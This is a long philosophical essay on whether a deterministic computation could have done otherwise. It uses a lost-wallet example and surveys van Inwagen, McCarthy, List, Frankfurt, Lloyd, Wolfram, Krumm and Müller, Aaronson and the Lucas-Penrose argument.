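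## If the program fixes the outcome, could anyone have done otherwise?

Suppose Maria finds a wallet containing £200 on an empty street and keeps it. Most people would blame her, partly because they think she could have handed it in. Now suppose her decision was a computation with no random element, so only one output was possible. Her wish for the money may have made the difference to what she did, but that doesn't show that she had an alternative.

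### The consequence argument

The American philosopher Peter van Inwagen gave the best-known argument that she had none, most fully in *An Essay on Free Will* (1983). He called it the consequence argument. Applied to Maria, it runs as follows:

1. If determinism is true, the state of the world before Maria's birth and the laws of nature together entail that she keeps the wallet.
2. Maria has no choice about the state of the world before her birth.
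3. She has no choice about the laws of nature.
4. If people have no choice about one fact, and no choice about whether it leads to another, they have no choice about the other fact either.
5. So if determinism is true, Maria has no choice about keeping the wallet.

Van Inwagen wrote N*p* for "*p* is true, and nobody has, or ever had, any choice about whether *p*". Step 4 is the rule that N*p* and N(*p* → *q*) imply N*q*. This rule seems right in ordinary cases. If nobody has a choice about whether the sun will explode, or about whether the explosion would end life on Earth, then nobody has a choice about life on Earth ending.

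In a computation, the rules, the first stored states and all the later inputs take the place of the distant past. A given program with given data has one output, just as 7 + 5 has one sum, so imagining a different output means imagining a contradiction. The essay *two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* calls such an imagined world "logically incoherent". The computational version of the argument is still no stronger than the original, even though the laws of nature might have been different and arithmetic could not. The contradiction arises only if we hold Maria's program and data fixed, and mathematics did not require her to have that program or to come across that wallet. We still need the physical past and the laws to account for those facts.

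If the program included a random step, the past and the laws of nature would no longer entail that Maria keeps the wallet, but she would gain no control. If her brain generated a random digit, and she kept the wallet on a 1 and handed it in on a 0, she could do nothing to make the digit a 0.

In 1996 the philosophers Thomas McKay and David Johnson found a flaw in step 4. Suppose I have a coin and don't toss it. I have no choice about its not landing heads, since I can't make a coin land heads. For the same reason, I have no choice about its not landing tails. Van Inwagen's rules then imply that I have no choice about its landing neither heads nor tails, but I do, because I could have tossed it. Van Inwagen accepted the counterexample and tightened his definition. Roughly, people have no choice about a fact only if it would still have held had they done any of the other things they were able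 to do. This rescues the argument, but it also shows how much the argument depends on what "able" means.

The American philosopher David Lewis disputed the third premise in 1981. If the laws are deterministic and Maria had handed the wallet in, then either a law would have been broken or the universe would have started out differently. Gallow points out in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking* that standard theories of counterfactuals have to accept one or the other. Lewis accepted a small breach of law just before the choice. He denied that this would give Maria the power to break laws, which she would have if she could throw a stone faster than light. On his view, she only needs to be able to hand the wallet in, and if she had done so, a breach that she did not cause would have come first. Gallow finds both options unattractive, since it seems true that handing in a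 wallet would neither have broken a law nor have changed the early universe. He proposes a theory of counterfactuals that avoids both.

### What she would have done if she had chosen to

An older compatibilist reply appears in *Ethics* (1912), where the British philosopher G. E. Moore suggested that "she could have done otherwise" means that she *would* have done otherwise if she had chosen to. This is true of Maria even if determinism is true. The police station was open and nothing stopped her from walking there, so if she had chosen to hand the wallet in, she would have done so.

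The standard counterexample is someone who cannot make the choice. The philosopher Keith Lehrer imagined being offered a bowl of small red sweets and having a pathological aversion to them, perhaps because they look like drops of blood. It is true that he would take one if he chose to, but the aversion leaves him unable to choose to, so he could not have taken one.

*Mechanical Choices* (List, 2023) discusses the legal philosopher Michael Moore's repair to the conditional account of "could have done otherwise". Moore sets two conditions. The agent would have acted otherwise if they had chosen to, and they would have chosen otherwise if they had wanted to badly enough. A drug addict may meet the first condition but not the second, because no amount of wanting would have produced the choice.

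List thinks this is still too weak, because even the closest situations in which the "if" clauses are true may be very different from the actual one. If determinism is true, the universe might have had to be different at the Big Bang. Both of Moore's conditionals could therefore be true of someone who could not have acted, chosen or even wanted otherwise. List concedes that compatibilists in this tradition will see that as the whole point of the analysis, and that his objection relies on incompatibilist intuitions. Lehrer's counterexample is more damaging because it doesn't rely on those intuitions, since compatibilists also want to say that the man in it could not take a sweet.

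### "I can, but I won't"

Computer scientists had a practical reason to define "can", because a program that plans its actions has to work out what it can do, even though it is a deterministic machine that will do only one thing. *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy and Hayes, 1969) treats the world as a set of connected automata. Each automaton's state determines the signals it sends, and that state and the signals it receives determine its next state. To find out what one automaton can do, we disconnect its output wires and feed in signals ourselves. The automaton *can* bring about a result if some sequence of signals on those wires would produce it, whether or not the automaton would actually have sent them.

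Take two automata, A and B, which both start in state 0. A adds 1 to its state at every step. It sends B the signal 2 when its own state is 0, and the signal 1 at all other times. B adds each signal it receives to its state:

| Time | A's state | A's actual signal | B's actual state | Signal we feed in | B's state with our signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
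| 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Left alone, B goes from state 0 to state 2 and keeps rising, so it is never in state 1. But if A's wire had carried a 1 at time 0, B would have gone to state 1. So A can put B in state 1, although A never will. McCarthy (2000) sums this up as "I can, but I won't".

In the original example, a third automaton adds twice its own signal to B. It *cannot* put B in state 1, because A's first signal takes B to at least state 2 whatever the third automaton sends. So even in a deterministic system, there is a difference between what a machine won't do and what it can't do.

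On this definition, what A can do depends on its place in the system and not on what is inside it. That is odd when applied to people, and the results depend on where we cut the wires. If we cut at the joints, a person can jump over a building, because some motion of the joints would carry them over. If we cut where nerve signals reach the muscles, nobody can jump over a building, but someone who has never tried a unicycle can ride one. If we cut further in, so the person must rely on what they know, they can't dial the President's private number, even though they could if someone read them the digits. McCarthy and Hayes think each of these senses of "can" is useful. If we kept narrowing the sense, people could do only what they actually do, and the word "can" would be superfluous.

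If we cut at the nerves, Maria could have handed the wallet in, but Lehrer could also have taken a sweet. To get the right answer about both, we would have to cut somewhere between a person's compulsions and their decisions, and the definition doesn't specify where. The definition makes the conditional reply precise but doesn't solve the reply's main problem. In his 2000 paper, McCarthy explicitly leaves out questions of credit and blame. He was interested in the choices people have, and remarked that East Germany denied its citizens choices in his sense but did not deny them the freedom that some people hope to find in quantum mechanics.

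### Options as part of the procedure

The definition describes choices from the outside, while McCarthy's *Simple Deterministic Free Will* (2002) describes the machine that makes them. A choosing machine first works out which actions are available and what each would lead to, then does the one whose result it prefers. In McCarthy's example, greedy John can end up with $2 million or $1 million. John's theory of what his actions would lead to doesn't include which one he will take, so the theory is non-deterministic. His preference for more money then determines his choice.

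McCarthy's test depends on how a system works inside as well as on how it behaves. A noughts-and-crosses program that compares the results of its possible moves has a little free will in his sense, but one that makes the same moves by looking up each position in a table has none. The bacterium that tumbles more when sugar is falling also has none, because its rule goes straight from situation to action.

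He suggests an experiment to test whether apes compare results. An ape chooses which side of a shelf a treat falls from, and six baffles then deflect the treat to that ape or to a rival. The baffles have 64 possible settings. If an ape that had practised on 32 of them got the other 32 right without further trial and error, it would probably be predicting where the treat would go.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky explains "could" in a similar way in *Possibility and Could-ness* (2008). He starts from simple planning programs, which build a list of reachable states and search it for a goal. He thinks human brains do something similar, and that when a brain marks a state as reachable, the person feels they could go there. The procedure can't skip straight to the one action it will output, because it determines that action by comparing several. So a man who would never kill himself can truly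 say that he could jump off a cliff if he wanted to, although it is physically impossible that he will.

Gary Drescher's talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation* (2009) describes a simulated creature with fruit on one side and a cliff on the other. The program fixes everything that will happen, but the creature moves towards the fruit *because* it works out what would happen if it went the other way. Drescher calls anything that works like this a choice machine. He says that arguing the creature makes no choice because the outcome was already fixed is like arguing that a computer does no addition because the total was already fixed. A fatalist creature that saw no point in working out the consequences of its actions would do worse.

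Drescher also disputes the consequence argument's premise about the past. If determinism is true, he raises his right hand now if and only if the universe a billion years ago was in a state that would lead, by the laws of physics, to his raising it. He can't change or cause anything in the past, but he claims to have as much choice about whether the universe was in such a state as about whether he raises his hand, because he can work out what would be true of the past if he raised it. Van Inwagen could answer that this shows only that the two facts go together, and that someone with no choice about either would find the same connection. They disagree about whether having a choice requires more than being able to select an act for the sake of what would then be true.

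*What a reduction of "could" could look like* makes the idea of options still more exact. It describes a program that looks for proofs of statements of the form "if I output A, the result is U", for various actions and results, and then takes the action with the best result. This works only if the program doesn't prove too early what it will do. If it proved that it would not output A, then "if I output A" would be false, and in ordinary logic a false "if" clause implies anything, including that A would lead to disaster or to a fortune. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, argue that programs which are part of the world they reason about need a theory of logically impossible suppositions. If they are right, a full account of "could" for computations needs such a theory as well as a list of options.

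One reader of Yudkowsky's post objected that possibility of this kind is only ignorance. Someone who knew no astronomy might think Mars could be anywhere in its orbit and, even after learning the laws, still say it could be elsewhere if it wanted to. But the comparison omits an important difference, which is that Mars does not move by comparing orbits, whereas Maria's act depends on how she compares keeping the wallet with returning it. Still, the fact that she considered returning it doesn't show that she could have done so in van Inwagen's sense. Yudkowsky accepts this in the comments and says that choosing does not require that a different choice was physically possible. His account explains well why a determined creature should deliberate and why its options feel open, but blame may require a stronger kind of alternative.

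### Possible in slightly different circumstances

Christopher Taylor and Daniel Dennett think that critics of determinism use too narrow a test of whether someone could have done otherwise. *Who's Afraid of Determinism?* (2002) distinguishes two senses of "possible." In the narrow sense, an act is possible only if it happens in some situation *exactly* like the actual one up to that moment. If determinism is true, nobody could ever have done otherwise in this sense. In the broad sense, an act is also possible if it happens in a situation that differs slightly from the actual one.

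The philosopher J. L. Austin described a golfer who misses a short putt and is annoyed because he could have holed it. Austin insisted he meant that the golfer could have holed it in exactly the same conditions. But in a deterministic world, if a champion and a beginner both miss a putt, both will miss it in every exact replay, so exact replays can't show how good either player is. If we vary the breeze and the grip a little, the champion holes nearly every putt and the beginner holes few. We use this kind of evidence when we say that the champion could have holed the putt.

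Maria may be like the champion. If the wallet had contained a photograph of a child, or if a friend had just done her a favour, perhaps she would have handed the wallet in. Someone with an irresistible compulsion to keep things would have kept it in either case. The broad sense therefore distinguishes Maria from people with compulsions, which the simple conditional failed to do.

Dennett concludes that determinism doesn't make everything inevitable, since many creatures can foresee harm and avoid it. McCarthy distinguishes such avoidance from choice. A blink reflex protects the eye without comparing options, whereas an animal that weighs whether to push through thorny bushes is choosing.

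A critic can accept that Maria is capable of honesty and still ask how she could have used that capacity on the day, when the wallet held no photograph. Taylor and Dennett would say that she can have the capacity even if she would not use it in an exact replay, just as a car that can do 100 miles an hour still has that ability while doing 50. This is a good account of ability, but it leaves open whether it is fair to blame someone for not using an ability when everything about the situation ensured that they wouldn't.

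### Possible for the agent

List thinks people have alternatives that are more than conditional, even if physics is deterministic. He argues that no good explanation of human behaviour can do without assuming such alternatives. For example, political scientists explain why people vote for a certain party by assuming that voters had several parties to choose from, considered them in some way and picked one. Even a theory that predicts the choice includes the others as possible, like the untaken branches of a decision tree. If the assumption also conflicts with nothing else in science, List thinks we should believe it for the same reason that we believe in electrons.

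The apparent conflict is with physical determinism. List replies that a system can be deterministic when we describe it in full physical detail and indeterministic when we describe it in terms of beliefs, aims and options. An act is an *agential possibility* for Maria if her situation, described in those terms, can lead to it. Suppose there are only four microstates she could be in when she picks up the wallet:

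| Microstate at noon | Maria's state as an agent | Microstate a minute later | Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| m₁ | Wants the money, thinks keeping it is wrong, undecided | n₁ | Keeps the wallet |
| m₂ | The same | n₂ | Hands it in |
| m₃ | The same | n₃ | Keeps the wallet |
| m₄ | Has an irresistible compulsion to keep it | n₄ | Keeps the wallet |

Each microstate has only one successor, so the physics is deterministic. But m₁, m₂ and m₃ all realise the same state of mind, and that state can lead to either act. If Maria was undecided, she could, as an agent, have kept the wallet or handed it in, but if she was under the compulsion, she could only have kept it. A realistic model would have a vast number of microstates for each state of mind, and the compulsion would count as irresistible only if all of its microstates led to the same act.

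An obvious objection is that this openness is only ignorance. Maria was actually in one microstate, say m₁, and anyone who knew that could have predicted that she would keep the wallet. List answers that whether a system is deterministic depends on the level at which we describe it, and that it would be arbitrary to let only the lowest level count. We don't consider institutions and ecosystems less real than electrons because they are made of smaller things, so we shouldn't consider higher-level indeterminism less real either.

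He is right that the openness is more than ignorance. Even someone who knew Maria's exact microstate would find that her state of mind, as such, could lead to either act, because this is a fact about how states of mind relate to physics. But such facts are common. If a die has already landed under a cup, "someone has thrown the die" is still compatible with six results, but this die can no longer show a different one. Critics will say that Maria, in m₁, likewise could not have acted differently.

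List objected that the situations in which Michael Moore's agent chooses differently might require a different beginning of the universe, and the same objection seems to apply to List's own account. If physics is deterministic, Maria could have been in m₂ only if the universe had always been at least slightly different. List can reply that her history *as an agent* could have been exactly the same up to noon, with the same beliefs, wishes and experiences, and that only this history matters to what an agent can do. This is his central disagreement with van Inwagen. If "could have" means possible given every physical detail, the consequence argument succeeds against any determined computation, but if it means possible given the situation Maria faced as a decision-maker, the argument fails, because that description of her situation doesn't entail what she did.

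Ordinary talk of ability usually fits List's reading better. But openness alone is not enough to make anyone free. List mentions that a warm atmosphere, described in terms of temperature and pressure, may or may not produce a thunderstorm, but the atmosphere doesn't choose which happens. For free will, he also requires the agent to have aims and beliefs that make a difference to what the agent does.

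### Does responsibility need alternatives?

Some compatibilists think this search for alternatives is unnecessary. Dennett's example is Martin Luther, who refused to take back his criticism of the Church and supposedly said, "Here I stand; I can do no other." We do not think less of Luther for having had no alternative. List replies that Luther did have an alternative. He could have recanted, but only by abandoning his values, which he was not prepared to do.

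In 1969 the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt described a harder case, adapted here to Maria. A neurosurgeon called Black wants her to keep the wallet and has secretly put a device in her brain. If she shows any sign that she is about to decide to hand it in, the device will make her decide to keep it. She shows no such sign and decides to keep it for her own reasons, so the device does nothing. With the device in place she could not have handed the wallet in, yet she seems just as much to blame as she would be without it. Frankfurt concluded that people can be responsible for what they do even if they could not have done otherwise. His case is also awkward for the view that causes are difference-makers, because Maria would have kept the wallet even if she had not decided to on her own.

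Robert Kane, David Widerker and Carl Ginet developed the main reply, which is that the device has to predict Maria's decision from some earlier sign. If the sign guarantees her decision, then something before the decision determined it, and people who think determinism rules out responsibility will not agree that she is to blame. If the sign doesn't guarantee her decision, she might have shown no sign and still have decided to hand the wallet in, so she had an alternative.

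This reply works for libertarians, because it shows that Frankfurt's case can't prove to them that a determined person is responsible. It is less useful to compatibilists who require alternatives. They already accept that determined people can be responsible, so they can't reject the case on the grounds that an earlier state determined Maria's decision. The device also removes the alternatives that Taylor, Dennett and List describe, since she would still have kept the wallet in slightly different circumstances and whatever microstate realised her state of mind. These compatibilists could say that she still had a choice between keeping it by herself and being forced to by the device. But if she had begun to decide the other way, the device would have taken over before she had decided anything, and it is hard to believe that such a slight alternative makes her blameworthy.

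The case also challenges the view that determinism excuses Maria. Suppose her decision was determined, and compare her situation with and without the device. Adding the device removes her remaining alternatives but doesn't seem to make her any less blameworthy. If she is not to blame in either case, the reason is more likely to be how her decision came about than her lack of alternatives.

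## Does being unpredictable make a computation free?

Black's device works only if it can predict what Maria is about to decide. Several scientists and philosophers have argued that nobody could predict every decision, even if the past determines everything. Some think freedom consists in this limit on prediction, while others think the limit explains only why people feel free.

### A forecast that goes out of date when you believe it

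The British neuroscientist Donald MacKay was willing to assume that the brain is a mechanism with no causal gaps. In *Man as a Mechanism*, MacKay (1960) imagined a super-scientist who examines a man's brain, calculates what he is about to decide and writes down the prediction. The scientist then seems to know the decision before the man has made it. MacKay asked what would happen if the man read the prediction and believed it.

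If the paper described the man's metabolism, believing it would make no difference. If it described his breathing, reading it might excite him and change how fast he breathed, but the scientist could allow for that and write a description that would be true once he had read it. MacKay thought this correction was impossible when the paper describes the part of the brain that takes in the description. Believing the description would change the state of that part, so the description would be out of date. It may be accurate as long as the man doesn't see it, but he would be wrong to believe it.

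MacKay held that a truth is something anyone would be right to believe, so he concluded that the man's choice was "logically indeterminate" for the man himself. The man can rightly believe that he has a decision to make and that nobody will make it if he doesn't. The indeterminacy is in what he can consistently believe, so the chain of causes in his brain may still be complete.

Major C. W. Hume, a member of the audience, asked about a scientist who keeps the real forecast secret. The scientist works out that a man who is told he will choose porridge will choose prunes "out of cussedness", so the scientist writes down "prunes" and tells him "porridge". MacKay replied that the scientist still could not offer the man the forecast that the scientist believed. He was right, but he concedes that there is a correct forecast and that someone has it. The man's inability to use that forecast does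 not make his choice open.

Fink, in *Indeterminacy of a Free Choice*, doubts that even this much is true in general, because a forecast might take its own effects into account. Breakfast shows when that would work:

| The man's temperament | If he hears "porridge" | If he hears "prunes" | Forecast that stays true when he hears it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrary | Prunes | Porridge | None |
| Set on porridge | Porridge | Porridge | "Porridge" |
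| Suggestible | Porridge | Prunes | Either |

MacKay is right that a description of the man's brain as it was before he read the paper becomes outdated when he reads it, because reading it changes his brain. But the scientist can still give him a true forecast of what he will later choose, unless he is contrary and would do the opposite of whatever he was told.

### A decider that defeats every forecaster

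The contrary man could be a machine. MacKay agreed that one could program a computer to have the same logical structure, although he denied that a computer believes anything. Ismael, in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a device designed to act against any prediction that it receives. Suppose that it has a red lamp, a green lamp and a slot for forecasts:

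1. The forecaster knows everything about the device and the laws of physics, and can calculate as fast as it likes.
2. The forecaster must put a forecast into the slot a minute before the device lights a lamp.
3. If the forecast is "red", the device lights the green lamp. If the forecast is "green", it lights the red one.
4. The forecaster has no other forecast to give, so whichever it gives is false.

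More knowledge would not help, because the forecaster already knows how the device works. Ismael sets the device against a Laplacean intelligence, an imaginary being that knows the position and momentum of every particle and can calculate the whole future from them. The paradox shows that no predictor can succeed if it must reveal its forecasts to a device like this. Takács draws a stronger conclusion from the same kind of paradox, that no Laplacean intelligence could exist and that scientific determinism contradicts itself. But the device is deterministic and could be built with a few crossed wires. Anyone who sees "red" go into the slot, including the forecaster, knows that the green lamp will light. If the forecaster entered that forecast in the slot instead, it would become false.

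It would be odd to call the device free, since anyone who controls the slot controls the lamps. Major Hume's scientist could likewise get the contrary man to eat prunes every morning by predicting porridge. Ismael (2016), in *The Paradox of Predictability*, asks whether you could adopt a policy of acting against any prediction you are told, and most people would say they could. But unlike the device, a person who noticed someone exploiting the policy could drop it. That ability looks much more like freedom than the ability to defeat predictions does.

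### What Lloyd proved about deciders

The contrary device needs someone to show it a forecast. In *A Turing test for free will*, the physicist Seth Lloyd (2013) considers deciders that can work out forecasts for themselves. He assumes that deciders are physical systems that a computer could in principle simulate. His first result follows from Turing's proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether that program will ever finish. If deciders are programs, no general method can determine whether each one will ever reach a decision, let alone what it will decide.

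Real deciders have deadlines, though. A dog that has not decided to flee by a certain point will have to fight. Lloyd therefore gives each decider a limited number of steps and counts silence as a "no". Here is a slightly simplified version of his second proof:

1. Number all the deciders, and number all the yes-or-no questions.
2. Suppose that a forecaster could always work out, within the time limit, how any decider would answer any question.
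3. Build a new decider, G. When it gets question 1, it uses the forecaster to find out how decider 1 would answer question 1, and gives the opposite answer. It does the same with question 2 and decider 2, and so on.
4. G answers within the time limit, so it must be somewhere on the list. Suppose that it is decider 700.
5. When G gets question 700, it gives the opposite of what the forecaster expects decider 700 to answer. But G is decider 700, so the forecaster is wrong.

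Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument, because G reverses the answers on the diagonal of a table:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decider 1 | **Yes** | No | No |
| Decider 2 | Yes | **No** | Yes |
| Decider 3 | No | No | **Yes** |
| G | No | Yes | No |

So any general method for forecasting decisions must sometimes take longer than the decision itself. Lloyd applies similar reasoning to deciders that answer questions about themselves, and concludes that simulating your own decision process is less efficient than just deciding.

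Lloyd's proof rules out a forecaster that is fast enough for every decider and every question, but a particular person may still be easy to predict. Lloyd writes that for years he had lunch with his wife at the same restaurant in Santa Fe. He would study the menu for a long time, feel that anything was possible, and then order the half plate of chile rellenos, as his wife always knew he would. He goes beyond his proof when he writes that a decider cannot know her decision beforehand without effectively simulating the whole process, since many people know in advance what they will have for lunch.

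The "Turing test" in Lloyd's title consists of four questions that a decider asks itself. Am I a decider? Do I decide by a process that a computer could simulate? Can I model my own behaviour and that of other deciders, at least partly? Can I predict my own decisions? A decider that truthfully answers yes to the first three and no to the last is likely to believe it has free will. A thermostat fails because it cannot model itself. To Lloyd, a smartphone's operating system seems to meet the criteria, since it has to allocate memory and time to its own work. He says the test is for *believing* that one has free will. A compatibilist can therefore take his results to justify a central feature of free will, while an incompatibilist can use them to explain why people have the illusion of it.

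### Computational irreducibility and responsibility

The physicist and computer scientist Stephen Wolfram goes further. His book *A New Kind of Science* (2002) is largely about cellular automata, the kind of grid on which von Neumann built his self-reproducing machine. The simplest ones have a single row of cells, each either black or white. In one called Rule 110, a black cell turns white only if both its neighbours are black, and a white cell turns black only if its right-hand neighbour is black. Starting from a single black cell, written here as 1, the row develops like this:

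| Step | Row |
|---|---|
| 0 | 00000001 |
| 1 | 00000011 |
| 2 | 00000111 |
| 3 | 00001101 |
| 4 | 00011111 |
| 5 | 00110001 |
| 6 | 01110011 |
| 7 | 11010111 |

If a rule makes each cell copy its right-hand neighbour, the pattern moves one place to the left at every step, so anyone can say where it will be after a million steps. Rule 110, by contrast, is universal. Matthew Cook proved that it can run any program if given the right starting row, so no method could drastically shorten the work for every starting row. Wolfram calls a process *computationally irreducible* if nobody can find its outcome faster than by running every step, and he suspects that human brains are like this.

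Wolfram thinks this makes responsibility possible. According to Wolfram Science's *Responsibility [and free will]*, a note to the book, if the processes in our brains are irreducible, their outcomes can seem free of the underlying rules. It is then "reasonable" to hold the processes themselves responsible, and since they are part of us, to hold us responsible. He contrasts this with the usual assumption that if definite rules govern our brains, whatever caused those rules and our surroundings is responsible for what we do. Wolfram also thinks we blame young children and animals less because their computations are less sophisticated, so what they do depends more directly on their rules and surroundings.

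*Free Agency and Determinism* (Krumm and Müller, 2023) quotes the philosopher Selmer Bringsjord's objection that a will can appear free without being free. Wolfram's argument also applies to processes for which we don't hold people responsible. An epileptic seizure is a process inside a person, and its details may well be irreducible, but we don't blame anyone for having one. The explanation of why we excuse children is also weak, because toddlers are often harder to predict than their parents. Wolfram holds that nearly all processes that are not obviously simple are equally sophisticated, and a child's brain is not obviously simple.

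Whether a computation is irreducible also depends on what one wants to know. *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) gives the example of the air in a room. Its molecules move in very complicated ways, but a simple gas law, *pV* = *nRT*, relates its pressure, volume and temperature. People may be similar. Predicting every nerve impulse in Lloyd's brain might require simulating every step, but his wife could predict what he would have for lunch without knowing anything about his neurons.

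### John the cook and the computer in the safe

The physicists Marius Krumm and Markus Müller think irreducibility is the wrong thing to emphasize because it concerns how fast a process can be predicted. In their thought experiment, a cook called John can make thousands of different breakfasts. One night a machine scans him and his flat in perfect detail, and a computer locked in a safe starts simulating them. In the morning John remembers his late wife, who was Canadian, and makes an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup. When the experimenters open the safe, they find that the computer has predicted the same omelette. They tell John that his thoughts that morning had no effect, since his state the night before was enough to produce the prediction.

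Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, argue that we should say the same thing about John's free will whether the simulation finishes before breakfast or long afterwards. If so, it doesn't matter whether anyone could have predicted his choice before he made it. They ask whether the simulation had to contain something corresponding to his memory of his wife. If every successful simulation had to go through those thoughts, they were indispensable, but if a completely unrelated method could have produced "omelette", John has reason to worry that they were irrelevant.

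A process has *computational sourcehood* if reproducing its outputs typically requires running an almost exact step-by-step copy of it, however long the copy takes. Suppose a method could work out what John eats for breakfast without representing any of his thoughts, but needed a thousand years for each breakfast. The method would be consistent with irreducibility because it offers no shortcut, but it would count against sourcehood because it is not a copy.

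Whether processes like John have this property is a mathematical question. A textbook universal machine does simulate other machines step by step. If T is the machine being copied and U is the universal machine, then

C<sub>T</sub>(x, t) = φ(C<sub>U</sub>(⟨p<sub>T</sub>, x⟩, τ(t))).

Here C is the complete state of a machine, x is the input and p<sub>T</sub> is a description of T. The equation means that applying a simple function φ to U's state at some step τ(t) gives T's state after t steps. Krumm and Müller conjecture that something similar holds for a large class of machines T, whichever universal machine simulates them.

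The conjecture can't hold for every machine. Suppose a machine spends a long time calculating an enormous prime number and then outputs nothing. A universal machine could be built to recognise that machine's description and output nothing immediately. It is also hard to define which functions count as "simple". If φ could be any computable function, a machine that merely copied its input would count as simulating everything, because φ could do all the computing when the result was read. Krumm and Müller did not settle the conjecture.

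If people have computational sourcehood, that gives a good answer to the experimenters. John's state the night before was enough to produce the omelette only because it led to his thoughts about his wife, and even the computer in the safe had to go through a version of those thoughts. This fits well with the view that a person's reasons make a difference to what they do. But a thunderstorm might have computational sourcehood too, so the property can't be enough to make something an agent. *Substantive Agency and Computational Non-Anticipability* (Clech, 2026) adds the incompatibilist objection that a complete earlier mechanism may still fix the act, even if nobody can avoid simulating the process. Computational sourcehood would make John's thoughts a necessary stage on the way to breakfast, but it leaves open whether he was their ultimate source, which some philosophers require for anyone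 to deserve blame.

### Stronger kinds of unpredictability

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thinks that freedom would need a kind of unpredictability that no result about computation alone can supply. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, he separates "free will", which he considers largely outside science, from "freedom", a physical property. A system is free in his sense only if no outside observer could predict its behavior, or even give reliable odds for it, without destroying the system. Economists call uncertainty without reliable odds Knightian uncertainty. For example, I know the odds of drawing a red ball from an urn with fifty red balls and fifty blue ones, but not from an urn whose contents I haven't been told. Aaronson counts a radioactive atom as mechanistic because physics gives the odds of its decay. He hopes that a strict enough definition of freedom will also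 exclude the weather, since forecasters can arguably give well-calibrated odds of rain despite atmospheric chaos.

Aaronson considers it an open question whether brains are unpredictable in this way. Under quantum mechanics, an unknown quantum state cannot be copied perfectly, so if the details that matter in a brain are small enough, it might be impossible to scan a person well enough to predict them. His picture would be false if outsiders could predict people as well as they can predict a computer with a random-number generator. He accepts that unpredictability is not the same as free will, but he tends to see the Knightian kind as necessary for it.

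Azadi (2025), in *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency*, connects agency with unpredictability mathematically. An autonomous agent in this model has internal states that do not depend only on its present input, generates some of its actions from its own internal logic, and can read from and write to its surroundings. Azadi argues that such an agent must be able to carry out any computation to achieve arbitrary goals. It can use its surroundings as the tape of a Turing machine and its internal states as the machine's states. Some questions about whether it will ever reach its goals are then undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer all of them correctly.

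Azadi's argument depends mainly on the assumption about arbitrary goals. The bacterium arguably has all three of Azadi's features, but it can't pursue arbitrary goals, and a four-line table is enough to describe how it finds sugar. Undecidability also concerns whether something will *ever* happen, whereas we blame people for what they did by a particular time, and a long enough simulation could determine that. Even if every autonomous agent gives rise to undecidable questions, Rule 110 does too, and it has no goals.

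### The weather and a reliable friend

The weather counts against equating freedom with unpredictability. Nobody can say whether it will rain in Manchester on a particular afternoon a year from now, but the rain does not choose when to fall. Aaronson's definition may exclude the weather because we can give reliable odds for it, but a storm for which nobody could give reliable odds would be no more of an agent.

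Suppose you leave a wallet at an old friend's flat. She is short of money and could easily say she had never seen it, but you are certain she will give it back, and she does. Your certainty doesn't make her any less free, and we would normally praise her for being reliable. If you had no idea what she would do, you would have reason to trust her less. Fink calls "unpredictable" a very poor reconstruction of "free" and points out that an observer can get better at predicting someone without that person losing any freedom. Clech notes that List's account of free will does not require unpredictability either.

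Aaronson could reply that you can't predict your friend completely, and that he only denies freedom to people whom someone could predict completely. But suppose that a machine in a locked cupboard had been giving accurate odds on everything she did since she was born, and nobody had ever looked at them. She would have weighed the same reasons and made the same decisions without it. Discovering the machine doesn't seem to show that she had never been free. The threat to her would come from someone using the forecasts to manipulate her, and we can object to that without thinking that freedom consists in being unpredictable.

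### Why nobody can skip the deciding

The results are more useful as an account of what deciding is like for the person doing it. Fink thinks a choice is free only if the decider doesn't know what they will choose, at least while they are deliberating, because someone who already knew would have nothing left to weigh. Lloyd's proof shows that no general procedure could always give the result sooner than deliberating does. If Krumm and Müller's conjecture is true, then for many processes even a slow procedure would have to go through the same steps as the process itself. So a person facing a new or difficult choice can usually find out what they will do only by deciding.

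If Maria stopped thinking about the wallet and waited to see what she did, she would be making a different decision from the one she would otherwise have made. She would probably end up keeping the wallet, since it is already in her hand.

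## Would organisms be freer if they were not computations?

Lloyd and Wolfram look for freedom within computation. Other writers reject the first premise of the argument against agency, that everything an organism does is the running of a computation. Many of them hope that rejecting it will restore organisms' control over what they do. But an organism could fail to be a computation and still control nothing. An imaginary lamp could flash in a pattern that no program can generate, for example, and still have no control over its flashes.

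### Gödel's theorem and the mathematician

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that a theorem Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 shows people are not machines. The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). Gödel's theorem is about formal systems. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules that a machine could use to produce theorems one after another. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. For any formal system F that includes basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a statement, G(F), that amounts to "F does not prove this statement". If F is consistent, it cannot prove G(F), so G(F) is true.

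1. Suppose that a mathematician's reasoning is a computation. Then some formal system F proves exactly what the mathematician can prove.
2. The mathematician's reasoning is consistent, so F is consistent and cannot prove G(F).
3. The mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G(F) is true.
4. So the mathematician can prove something that F cannot, which contradicts step 1.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam had already pointed out that arguments of this kind require the mathematician to know that F is consistent. Without that knowledge, the mathematician has only Gödel's proof that *if* F is consistent, then G(F) is true, and F can prove that too. Gödel also showed that a consistent system of this sort cannot prove its own consistency, and nobody has shown that people can do any better with a system complicated enough to describe their own reasoning. Gottlob Frege thought his axioms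 for arithmetic, a simpler system, were secure until Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in them in 1902. People could therefore be computations that sometimes make mistakes, or consistent ones that cannot prove they are consistent.

The philosopher C. H. Whiteley made a similar point with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone else can see that it is true, but Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it. That doesn't show that they have a kind of mind he lacks.

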